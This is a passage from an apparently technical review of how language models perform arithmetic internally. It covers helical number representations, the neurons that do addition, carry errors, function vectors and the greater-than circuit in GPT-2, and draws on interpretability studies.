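*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later located the addition in Llama 3.1 8B much more precisely. The study used questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model seems to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Engels and colleagues had found that language models place months on a circle, but Llama does not seem to answer by rotating half a turn from August.

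The model first brings the inputs together at the last token of the prompt, where "six" arrives at about layer 15 and "August" by layer 18. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find an eight-dimensional subspace for each input just before the layer-18 MLP. Copying the month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Such copying produced the expected answer in 93.4% of test pairs for the month and 97.5% for the number of months. After the MLP, accuracy for the input month dropped by about 80 points, while a subspace for the answer now worked in 85.2% of pairs. The layer-18 MLP had therefore combined the two inputs.

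But the combined result could be either 14 or February. To find out which, the researchers copied the answer subspaces between different kinds of prompt. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, this worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model answer "14". For months, this worked in more than 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying them produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet discarded the extra 12 months.

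This also explains many of the model's mistakes. With up to 24 months to add, the model was always right if the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time if the sum was larger. If the model were rotating around a circle of months, passing the end of the year would make no difference. When the model got a months question wrong, copying its result into an ordinary sum still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. For example, it could work out that twenty months after October is month 30, but not which month that is.

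Llama represents the months in a circle, but at the last token this circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This fits Engels and colleagues' earlier finding that moving a representation around such a circle changes the answer, because changing the input month's position changes what the model adds, whatever method it then uses. How the model converts 14 to February remains unexplained.

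### The neurons that add

In the layer-18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. Feucht and colleagues found them by checking which neurons write mainly into the DAS subspace for the answer to ordinary sums. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Almost all the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28.

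The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company Goodfire's summary of the work, gives 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle with period 5, the model adds 1 and 3 to get 4. On the circle with period 10, it adds 6 and 8 to get 4, because 14 wraps around. On the circle with period 2, it adds 0 and 0 to get 0. These results identify 14 only when combined with those from the larger circles.

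Each neuron in a SwiGLU layer multiplies two factors computed from its input, which suits addition on a circle. In questions about hours, the first factor of one neuron with period 5 responds when the starting time is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its second factor responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Both factors respond to "six hours after 15:00". For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the starting value and the amount to add between their factors in this way. For ordinary sums, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers.

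As in the small networks, the additional circles help separate neighbouring answers. When the researchers switched off the two neurons with period 2, the model gave less probability to the correct month and more to the months on either side of it.

Feucht and colleagues also rotated the circles directly. They trained probes on ordinary sums to find each circle, then used them to change the model's sum in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so moving the point on every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers shifted to the intended targets. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, and the results varied a lot between prompts. The method worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".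 The researchers show the results as heatmaps without giving a success rate. I therefore put more weight on the copying experiments, which used values that the model had produced itself.

The account also fits weekdays less well. The copying experiments worked best when the researchers assumed that the model counts Monday as 5, but rotating the circles worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers have no good explanation for the difference. All the results come from one model and from questions about going forwards in time.

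### Carries as a continuous quantity

These experiments used numbers that fit into one token. Some models split numbers into digits, so they write a multi-digit answer one digit at a time, from left to right. Before writing the first digit, these models have to compute whether the columns further right will produce a carry.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied addition in Qwen3-4B in *The Shape of Addition*, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They recorded the final layer's representation at every digit of the answer and trained probes to read several quantities from it. For the fifth digit, probes read the last digit of the column's sum with 98.6% accuracy, the incoming carry with 96.8%, the digit the model was about to write with 98.8%, and the correct digit with 94.9%. The representation therefore often contains information about the correct digit even when the model writes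 a wrong one.

They argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the actual carry, 1, and the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

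If the model's estimate of this quantity is slightly noisy, it should make mistakes mainly when the true value is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues model the noise as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. At a carry potential of 1.51, the predicted error rate is practically zero. At 1.1 it is about 2%, and at 1.02 it is about 34%, because a small error can push the estimate below 1. The real rate of off-by-one errors followed this pattern fairly well, with an R² of 0.80.

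However, a model that predicts the carry from only one column ahead could make the same mistakes. If that column adds up to 9, the carry depends on columns the model doesn't use, so it can't determine the carry. The carry potential is also close to 1 in these cases, so the errors would cluster near whole numbers even without a continuous estimate.

Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence in the representations themselves. They examined columns whose sum ends in 3, so that the correct digit is 3, 4 or 5 depending on the carry. The carry potential rose smoothly as the representations moved from one digit's cluster to the next, and the errors lay between the clusters. The researchers then drew a vector from the centre of the 4s to the centre of the 5s and added multiples of it to individual representations. Changing the digit took about 0.5 times the vector when the model had correctly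 written a 4 or 5, but only 0.1 to 0.3 times when it had written one of them by mistake. An extra carry therefore acts roughly as a shift along a direction in these columns, though the same vector might not work for columns whose sums end in another digit.

The carry was also the weaker part of the calculation. Wen and colleagues used the probes for the column sum and the carry to check and correct the model's digits, which raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% at the best setting. In a separate comparison, the two probes together reached 86.7%. Using the true carry instead of the estimated one raised this to 96%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

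Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro add two long numbers. Misaligning the two numbers and getting a borderline carry wrong together made up 87.9%, 62.9% and 92.4% of their mistakes respectively. In the carry errors, the models carried when the digits add up to 9 or failed to carry when they add up to 10. These errors fit a noisy threshold, but the percentages also include the misalignments, and the study's figures describe the models' answers, not their representations.

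### What the carries say about the residual error

The noise in the carry, σ, is a different quantity from the residual error. Wen and colleagues inferred σ from how often the model writes a wrong digit, and it measures noise along one direction. The residual error includes all changes in other directions, whether or not they affect the answer.

Their results suggest that some of the residual error reflects the carry rather than noise. The digit 3 can come from a column sum of 3 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, or 1 with a carry of 2, and these cases form separate clusters. Averaging over all of them to find a shift from 3 to 4 would count the differences between clusters as residual error, even though a probe can identify the carry from them with almost 97% accuracy. Because Wen and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, this describes the result of the addition, not how the model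 computed it.

The cause of the mistakes may also differ between models. GPT-J's typical error is an answer that is 10 too low, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it happens when the model converts the helix into an answer. GPT-J's late neurons promote answers at regular intervals, most often of 10, so a sum of 47 also raises the logits of 37 and 57. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but the researchers found that these errors weren't more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they would be if missed carries were the cause.

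### Pattern-matching neurons

According to a rival account, language models have no general method of addition. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and promote the answers that fit it. For 47 + 35, one neuron might promote answers between 75 and 90 and another might promote answers ending in 2, so only 82 gets support from both. In this account, no neuron has to calculate the exact sum, and the numbers don't have to lie on a line or a circle.

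Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether such neurons depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer in each format. In Llama-3-8B, the formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. The researchers then kept 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their average activations. This recovered nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed equally many random ones.

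The researchers also took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in the same circuit, not from different circuits. But both runs used the same two numbers, and the copied neurons were in the later layers, where the answer is already present. The test may therefore mainly show that the model uses the same neurons to write its answers in every format, and provide less evidence about how it calculates them.

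The rival accounts partly agree. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the most common labels for the shared neurons described the result's digit pattern, remainder or range. A neuron that responds to a particular remainder after division by 10 could also belong to the group that Feucht and colleagues describe as writing to the circle with period 10. The accounts disagree about whether these neurons form an organised system. The separate groups in layer 18, each with its own circle, suggest that at least some of them do. But those 28 neurons explain only one layer, and the late layers that convert the sum into an answer may well contain a looser collection of patterns. The labels are also fairly unstable, since only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons received the same set of labels in all three formats.

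Naganna and colleagues trained linear probes on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division together, and found a common "answer direction" for all four within each format. The representation would then encode 12 the same way after 7 + 5, 15 − 3, 3 × 4 and 24 ÷ 2. For Llama-3-8B, the probes' accuracy over about 990 different answers first exceeded 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92–97% at layer 29.

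This supports the claim that the result lies on a direction, but it is weak evidence about the operations. The model produces the token "12" by comparing its final representation with the same stored vector, whichever operation led to it. The representations of all four problems therefore have to become similar in at least that direction in the last few layers. The finding at layer 19 is more interesting, because the model still has over ten layers left. But the researchers didn't change the representation along this direction to see whether the answer would change too. If a probe distinguishes 990 answers, it probably uses a separate direction for each, so "answer direction" may refer to a set of directions.

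### Which part is a shift?

The helix formula gives a fairly precise answer for adding a fixed number k. The representation of a + k minus that of a is

k·c + the changes on the four circles.

The first part is a constant shift along the line, with length proportional to k. On each circle, the point for a turns by 360k/T degrees. If the circle has radius r, the point moves a distance of 2r·|sin(πk/T)| in a direction that depends on a. The point stays in place only if k is a multiple of T.

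| Number added | Shift along the line | Turn, period 2 | Turn, period 5 | Turn, period 10 | Turn, period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 2 | 2 steps | 0° | 144° | 72° | 7.2° |
| 5 | 5 steps | 180° | 0° | 180° | 18° |
| 10 | 10 steps | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |
| 50 | 50 steps | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° |
| 100 | 100 steps | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Adding a multiple of 10 leaves the three small circles unchanged, but it turns the circle with period 100 unless the number is also a multiple of 100. Addition is therefore a pure shift only for multiples of 100. The additional periods of 20 and 50 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama don't change this, since both divide 100.

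Over a short range of numbers, however, the large circle is almost straight. If one adds 10 to each of 20 consecutive numbers, a constant shift explains 88% of the squared movement on that circle. That share falls to 41% for 50 consecutive numbers and to zero for all positions on the circle. A researcher who tested adding 10 on the numbers from 20 to 39 could therefore reasonably conclude that it is a shift. Adding 1 would fail the same test, because it also moves numbers around the small circles, each of which repeats at least twice within that range.

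These shares follow from the formula, not from measured displacements. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how far apart the representations of a and a + k are, but not whether the displacements for different a point in the same direction. They also didn't put the line and the circles on a common scale, so one can't calculate how much of the total change a constant shift would explain.

The answers that came out 100 too high in Llama are consistent with this account. On every circle, 14 and 114 have the same position, so only a component that tracks size beyond 100 can distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it adds months, because the sums are always small. The prediction for adding 100 is harder to test in GPT-J, because adding 100 moves every number from 0 to 99 past the jump at 100, after which the line no longer continues as before.

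## Can one vector tell a network which operation to perform?

Adding 6 moves different numbers around the helix's circles in different directions, so it isn't a constant shift. Yet researchers can make a language model add 6 to most numbers by inserting the same vector each time. For this to work, the vector only has to specify the operation, since the later layers can do the addition.

Researchers extract such vectors from models during in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, early →", a language model will probably continue with "late". Its weights don't change and the prompt never mentions antonyms, so the model's activations at the last arrow must contain some information about the task.

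### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried averaging GPT-J's representations at the last token of many antonym prompts. They added the average to the residual stream for a prompt with a single word and no examples. At layer 12, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, then replaced one head's output at the last token with its average output on intact prompts. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. They ranked GPT-J's 448 heads by this effect and kept the top 10, which attend mostly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average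 outputs,

v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + ā₁₀(t),

and to use it, one adds v(t) to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. Hendel and colleagues independently found a similar effect in 2023 and spoke of task vectors. As *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) explains, a task vector is typically an average of the whole residual stream instead of selected heads.

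Todd and colleagues tested more than 40 tasks. The table gives average accuracies for six of them: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
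| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only words that the model gets right when given ten proper examples, and they measure only whether the first token of the answer is right. Results also vary a lot by task. In one test of GPT-J without examples, the capitals vector worked 83% of the time and the past-tense vector 20%. But the vectors don't depend much on the format of the prompt. Given "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

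Some function vectors can also be combined. Adding the vector for copying the last item in a list to the vector for giving the capital of the first item, then subtracting the vector for copying the first item, produces a vector for giving the capital of the last item. In GPT-J, this combined vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from the task itself and 32% for ten examples. For translating the last item into French, however, the combined vector reached only 6%, compared with 16% for the extracted vector and 45% for ten examples. Vectors that select operations can therefore have a linear structure, whether or not the operations themselves shift their inputs.

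### Trigger or shift?

Tasks that run in cycles are the clearest evidence that a function vector is not an ordinary shift from, say, the representation of "hot" to that of "cold". With the same "next item" vector, GPT-J answered "Monday" for Sunday, "January" for December and "a" for z. As in modular addition, the displacements around a full cycle add up to zero, so a constant shift cannot explain any of these cycles.

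Lampinen and McClelland gave a more general argument in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (2020). Vectors can be added in any order with the same result, but the order of many operations matters. Adding 1 to 4 and then doubling gives 10, while doubling first gives 9. A network that stored numbers as logarithms could double them by adding a fixed vector, but it couldn't add 1 that way. Function vectors avoid this problem if they only select an operation, since the network can then apply each operation by a different method.

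Todd and colleagues also found that which tokens the vector for capitals makes more likely depends on the country in the prompt. For South Africa, the largest increases were for the first tokens of cities such as Pretoria, Johannesburg and Durban, and in another prompt they were for Damascus and Aleppo. London and Moscow, which are among the top tokens when one decodes the vector by itself, rose much less. The same tokens would rise most in every prompt if later layers simply passed the vector on to the output, so these results rule out a purely linear path. For capitals, the vector could still act as a shift in the middle layers that later layers decode nonlinearly.

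Their other two arguments are weaker. In the first, they note that function vectors usually decode to words of the right kind, such as past-tense verbs. The researchers built new vectors that decode to almost the same probabilities for all 50,000 tokens, but these worked less well, with accuracy on capitals falling from 83% to 29%. They conclude that a function vector contains more than a list of words to promote. But GPT-J's vectors have only 4,096 entries, so a vector that matched all the probabilities exactly should be nearly identical to the original apart from its length. The losses may come from the small mismatches that remained, or from the change in length.

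Function vectors also have almost no effect when added in the last third of the network. If they simply shifted the output, they should work there too, so Todd and colleagues infer that they depend on nonlinear computations in the middle layers. They contrast function vectors with the "get capital" offsets of Merullo and colleagues, which work best in late layers and barely at all in early ones. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* tries to explain these offsets.

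*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports that vectors trained directly to make a network perform a task are more accurate than extracted ones and can adapt to different layers. The network transforms these trained vectors largely linearly, mainly rotating those inserted early and lengthening those inserted late. An extracted vector might therefore fail in a late layer just because it points in the wrong direction for that layer.

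A more direct test is to subtract a query's representation without examples from its representation with examples. If the examples merely added a task vector, this difference would be the same for every query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared a fixed vector with a matrix that predicts the difference from the query's representation, and concluded that a fixed vector can't capture how the difference varies between queries. Replacing the matrix with a two-layer MLP increased accuracy further, to 77.74%. Function vectors probably work despite missing the variation between queries because later layers can identify the task from part of the difference.

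### Learning to add k from examples

When the task is to name a capital or an occupation, the query itself reveals part of the task. After "Taylor Swift →", "singer" is a plausible answer even without examples. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using numbers. Each prompt contains five examples of adding a constant k, such as "12 → 18" and "40 → 46", followed by a query such as "7 →". Here the model has to infer that k is 6 and answer 13. Each k from 1 to 30 is a separate task, and all 30 tasks use the same inputs, from 1 to 100. Llama-3-8B-instruct gets 87% of the answers right.

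A vector built from the top 33 attention heads, ranked one at a time, had an accuracy of only 31%. Hu and colleagues instead gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1, and trained all the weights together so that the weighted sum of head outputs made the model add k. A penalty pushed unneeded weights to zero, leaving 33 heads with weights above 0.2. After training on 25 values of k, the weighted sum reached 87% accuracy on the other five, compared with 92% for prompts with examples.

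To find out which heads carry k, they replaced a head's average output for one k with its average over all 30. This removes the information about k but keeps anything the tasks share, for instance that the answer should be a number. Only three heads turned out to matter much, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five examples, no added vector | 87% |
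| No examples, sum of 33 heads | 85% |
| The same, but only three heads carry k | 79% |
| Only two heads carry k | 61% |
| Only one head carries k | 21% |
| Three heads carry k, each in six dimensions | 76% |

A single head's low score doesn't mean that it lacks information. When the researchers multiplied a head's output by five or six, the three heads scored 85%, 83% and 66% on their own, while no other head in those layers exceeded 19%. The three heads seem to carry much the same information, and adding their outputs makes the signal strong enough.

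In prompts with examples, removing the information about k from these three heads reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. Removing it from three other heads chosen at random almost never affected accuracy. But 43% is still far better than guessing among 30 values of k, so other parts of the network must also carry information about k.

### Why 30 vectors need six directions

For each head, Hu and colleagues collected the 30 average outputs, one for each k, and looked for the directions in which they varied most. Six of the 128 directions accounted for 97% of the variance. Keeping only those six in each of the three heads left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76%.

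The 30 vectors, one for each value of k, lie along a curve that winds through six dimensions as k increases. They would vary along only one direction if the vector for k were c + ku, with c and u fixed, and along 29 if they were unrelated. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that if tasks differ only in a few underlying quantities, the information about them should concentrate in a small subspace. The add-k result fits that argument, though the single quantity k takes up six dimensions.

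Within this subspace, the researchers found directions along which the vectors rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. As in the helix for ordinary sums, the four short periods give the last digit, here of k, and the two long ones give its rough size.

Hu and colleagues checked this for the strongest head by keeping or removing parts of the subspace. When they kept only the four directions for the last digit, the model usually got that digit right even when the full answer was wrong. When they removed those four directions, errors in the last digit accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Removing the direction with period 2 made little difference, perhaps because the directions with period 10 already encode whether k is odd or even.

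These patterns also imply that the vectors for "add 3" and "add 4" should not add up to the one for "add 7". On a circle with period 10, adding the vectors for 3 and 4 gives a vector in the direction of 3.5 rather than 7.

### Is k a task or a number?

The part that all 30 add-k vectors share specifies the type of task, and the part that varies supplies k, much as an operand would. This case is therefore an imperfect example of a vector selecting an operation, because it also involves how the network represents one of its inputs.

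Hu and colleagues didn't test whether adding k is a shift, but their results make it unlikely. The vector for k is the same for every query, and even if x and k used the same circle, the model would still need a nonlinear step after adding their points, as in the pizza algorithm. That step could plausibly happen in the layer 18 MLP. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that this MLP combines the two numbers in a sum in Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, and the three heads deliver k shortly before it, in layers 13 and 15. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same MLP neurons combine x and k in the add-k task.

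The timing may be different when the model has to adjust a sum. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every example's sum is one too high. In Llama-3 8B, the heads responsible for the extra 1 are in layers 23 and 26, by which point the ordinary sum is presumably complete. In Mistral 7B, which the study tested with single-digit numbers, they are in the last two of 32 layers. At most two MLP layers can then process their output, so these heads may act almost directly on the answer.

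The add-k study also traced where k comes from. The three heads read mostly from the answer in each example, and the signal they extract there matches the difference between that answer and its input, even when the examples use different values of k. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes function vectors in general as roughly the sum of such signals, with more weight on examples that make the task clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

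Hu and colleagues found that when one example's signal is stronger than usual, the others tend to be weaker. For the strongest head, the ten pairwise correlations among the five examples' signals add up to about −1.74 on average, where the lowest possible total is −2.5. The researchers suggest that later examples correct errors from earlier ones.

Two smaller Llama models gave similar results. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads reached 70%, above the model's own 64% with examples. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the best weighted sum of heads reached only 61% and the top three heads 29%, against 91% with examples. Only one of those three heads had periodic patterns, while the outputs of the other two changed abruptly at 10 and 20. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen reads numbers digit by digit. A function vector may simply describe Qwen's method less well.

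### Task vectors in small transformers

In small networks trained on artificial tasks, one can watch the point at which a task vector stops acting like a shift. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from several hidden sources. In one experiment the sources were loaded dice, and the network had to predict the next roll without knowing which die produced the sequence. After a long sequence, the representation is approximately

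overall mean + task vector + vector for the current token.

When a sequence is too short to identify its source with certainty, the task vector is a weighted average of the vectors for the different dice. The weights closely follow the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to each die. The weights also affect the output. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with random weights, the predictions moved towards those for the new mixture, and the mismatch (measured by KL divergence, zero for identical predictions) fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

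In the formula, the task shifts every token's representation by the same vector. Yan and colleagues measured how much of the variation across combinations of task and token the formula leaves unexplained. With dice, the next roll doesn't depend on the current one, so the network doesn't need to combine task and token, and the unexplained share stayed below 1.5% in all six layers. In another experiment, each source had its own rules for which symbol tends to follow which, so the prediction depended on the task and the current symbol together. The unexplained share was below 2% in the first three layers, then rose to 12.5%, 42% and 51% in the next three. The task's effect is thus close to a constant shift in the early layers, but the later layers combine task and token in a way that a constant shift can't describe.

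Task vectors don't appear for every task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found them in small transformers trained on linear regression, but only in some prompt formats. Yan and colleagues found no stable task vectors when the network had to match brackets over long distances.

Networks seem to use different directions for new tasks than for familiar ones. Yan and colleagues trained networks on three common tasks and many rare ones, then tested them on tasks they had never seen. For dice, removing the directions of the common tasks' vectors more than erased the network's gain from context on the common tasks, but reduced its gain on new tasks by only 12%. Removing a separate, nearly perpendicular subspace reduced the gain by 4% on common tasks and 96% on new ones. In 12 pretrained language models, the word tasks from Todd and colleagues were separated from unnatural variants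 of them in a similar way, with one partial exception, but the researchers didn't intervene in those models. If the pattern holds, a vector extracted from familiar tasks may be of little use for understanding how a model handles an operation it has to work out from the prompt.

### Spaces in which analogies work

The weights of attention heads can also reveal spaces where relations do look like shifts. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used two kinds of head in Llama-2-7b. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. Each head has a fixed matrix that determines what it reads from a representation and writes back. They summed the matrices of the top 80 concept heads and multiplied word representations by the result. This should keep mostly the words' meaning.

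They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the transformed representations, compared with 47% with the raw ones. The token heads' matrices worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Unlike the standard analogy test, this one apparently allowed the words in the question as answers, since those words often came up as wrong answers. A shift of zero would therefore fail, although the candidates were limited to words from the same task.

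Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 dimensions did no damage. This suggests that some of the residual error in earlier tests of word relations came from information unrelated to the relation, such as spelling when the relation concerns meaning. Discarding dimensions could make any relation look like a shift, because if all the vectors became equal, every difference between them would be zero. The search for the nearest word guards against this, since it could not pick out the right word if all the candidates had collapsed to a single point. Opposites still failed, as they must when a single shift has to work in both directions.

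*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* goes further and proposes that simple algebra within subspaces can solve in-context tasks. The analogies are consistent with that proposal, but they don't show that Llama does such algebra, because Feucht, Wallace and Bau ran the model on each word separately and did the subtraction and addition themselves.

### A network that has to use a shared shift

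In *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Dats (2026) built vector addition into a network that solves puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the grid that completes another pair by the same rule. An encoder turns each grid into vectors separately. For each example pair, the network subtracts the input's vectors from the output's. It averages these differences into a single vector x̂ and adds x̂ to the vectors of the new input c. A decoder then turns c + x̂ into the answer. The decoder never receives the examples, so x̂ is its only source of information about the rule.

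Trained from scratch, this network solved 6% of 400 test puzzles, compared with 3% for a GPT-style network that used about four times as much computation. With test-time training, which adjusts a network on each puzzle's own examples, this network solved 26% and the GPT-style network solved 19%. Using one average for the whole grid mattered most. A version with separate shifts for individual positions and a simpler encoding of position solved 3% without test-time training and 15.5% with it. Differences from the same puzzle had a mean cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.01 for differences from different puzzles.

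An encoder can therefore learn a space in which many visual rules are close to constant shifts, if its training rewards this. The result is weak evidence about networks trained without that reward. Even here, the decoder is nonlinear and could use x̂ as a signal for which rule to apply. The high cosine suggests that x̂ describes a shared change, but only on average over the grid, and changes at individual positions could still differ.

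## Is comparing two numbers a single direction?

An operation such as adding 3 can be described as a shift from one representation to another. Comparing takes two numbers and returns only yes or no, so there is no single starting representation to subtract from the result. Two of the four claims still make sense for comparison: that the two numbers lie on directions, and that the answer lies on one.

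### Differences have rank two, answers do not

A table of a − b, with a row for each number a and a column for each number b, has rank two. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the rows are (0, −1, −2), (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 0). Each row equals the one above plus (1, 1, 1), so every row is a weighted sum of the first two. The same is true for any larger set of numbers. A network that stores a and b along two directions can therefore compute a − b with one weighted sum.

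If each cell instead holds 1 when a is greater than b and 0 otherwise, the rows are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Every row after the first has a 1 in a column where all earlier rows have 0, so it can't be a linear combination of them. For n numbers, this table has rank n − 1. A network would need 99 products to build the table for the numbers from 1 to 100 as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends on a and one that depends on b. Computing a − b and checking whether the result is above zero takes much less computation, but the check is a threshold, which no linear map can compute.

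Without the threshold, the approximation is poor for numbers that are close together. If we write the answers as +1 and −1, with 0 for ties, the best multiple of a − b accounts for 67% of the table's sum of squares for 100 numbers, and the best rank-two table accounts for 82%. The rank-two table's entries are proportional to sin(π(a − b)/100), which corresponds to spacing the numbers around half a circle instead of along a line. The sine has the right sign for every pair, so a curve can also support a comparison.

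The network also needs to store the two numbers along different directions. If it adds a and b along the same vector u, the result is (a + b)u, which is 13u for 3 and 10, for 10 and 3, and for 6 and 7, so their order is lost. If it instead stores av₁ + bv₂, where v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, the projection on v₁ minus the projection on v₂ is a − b. Using u for one number and −u for the other would also give the difference, but the individual numbers could not be recovered from it.

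### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) made the first detailed study of comparison in a pretrained language model. They gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They scored it by adding up the probabilities of all valid end years and subtracting those of all invalid ones. The score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

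To find the parts of the model responsible, they fed individual components the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. If a component matters to the comparison, this makes the model more likely to predict years that are too early. They found that attention heads in the middle layers copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers use it. The score was still 72.7% when only these components and the connections between them received the real start year, but it fell to −36.6% when only the rest of the model received it.

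GPT-2 has to score every possible end year, so it needs a whole row of the answer table at once. The difference between the end year and the start year doesn't help here. A start year of 32 would subtract 32 from every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on how the scores differ from one another. The MLP layers therefore have to create the step from invalid to valid years in the scores. No single neuron can do this because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, a neuron always raises and lowers the same end years, and the start year affects only how strongly. Its contribution is a table of rank one. In one of the MLP layers, the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the greater-than pattern, although none did so alone.

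The vectors entering these MLP layers were neatly ordered by start year along a curve in the two directions of greatest variance. The causal tests didn't support the idea that GPT-2 compares years by their position on this curve, since removing the two directions hardly changed the score. The researchers also used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could read about a property, to erase the start year from the attention heads' output. The score fell only to 64.7%. They could not rule out that the MLP layers work as a lookup table, with a memorised set of valid end years for each start year. GPT-2 also used the circuit where it didn't apply, still predicting years after 32 for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17".

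Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined this task by approximating GPT-2's MLP layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Some features were cruder than a comparison. One raised the scores of late years, especially those above 60, regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even when the start year ended in 90. Another was active only for start years from 06 to 14 and favoured end years between 10 and about 30. Goodfire selected the features using a single sentence with the start year 1711, which may explain the narrow range of start years. Even so, the idea that many partial rules add up to a comparison fits the earlier results on neurons.

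### Sizes and answers that probes can read

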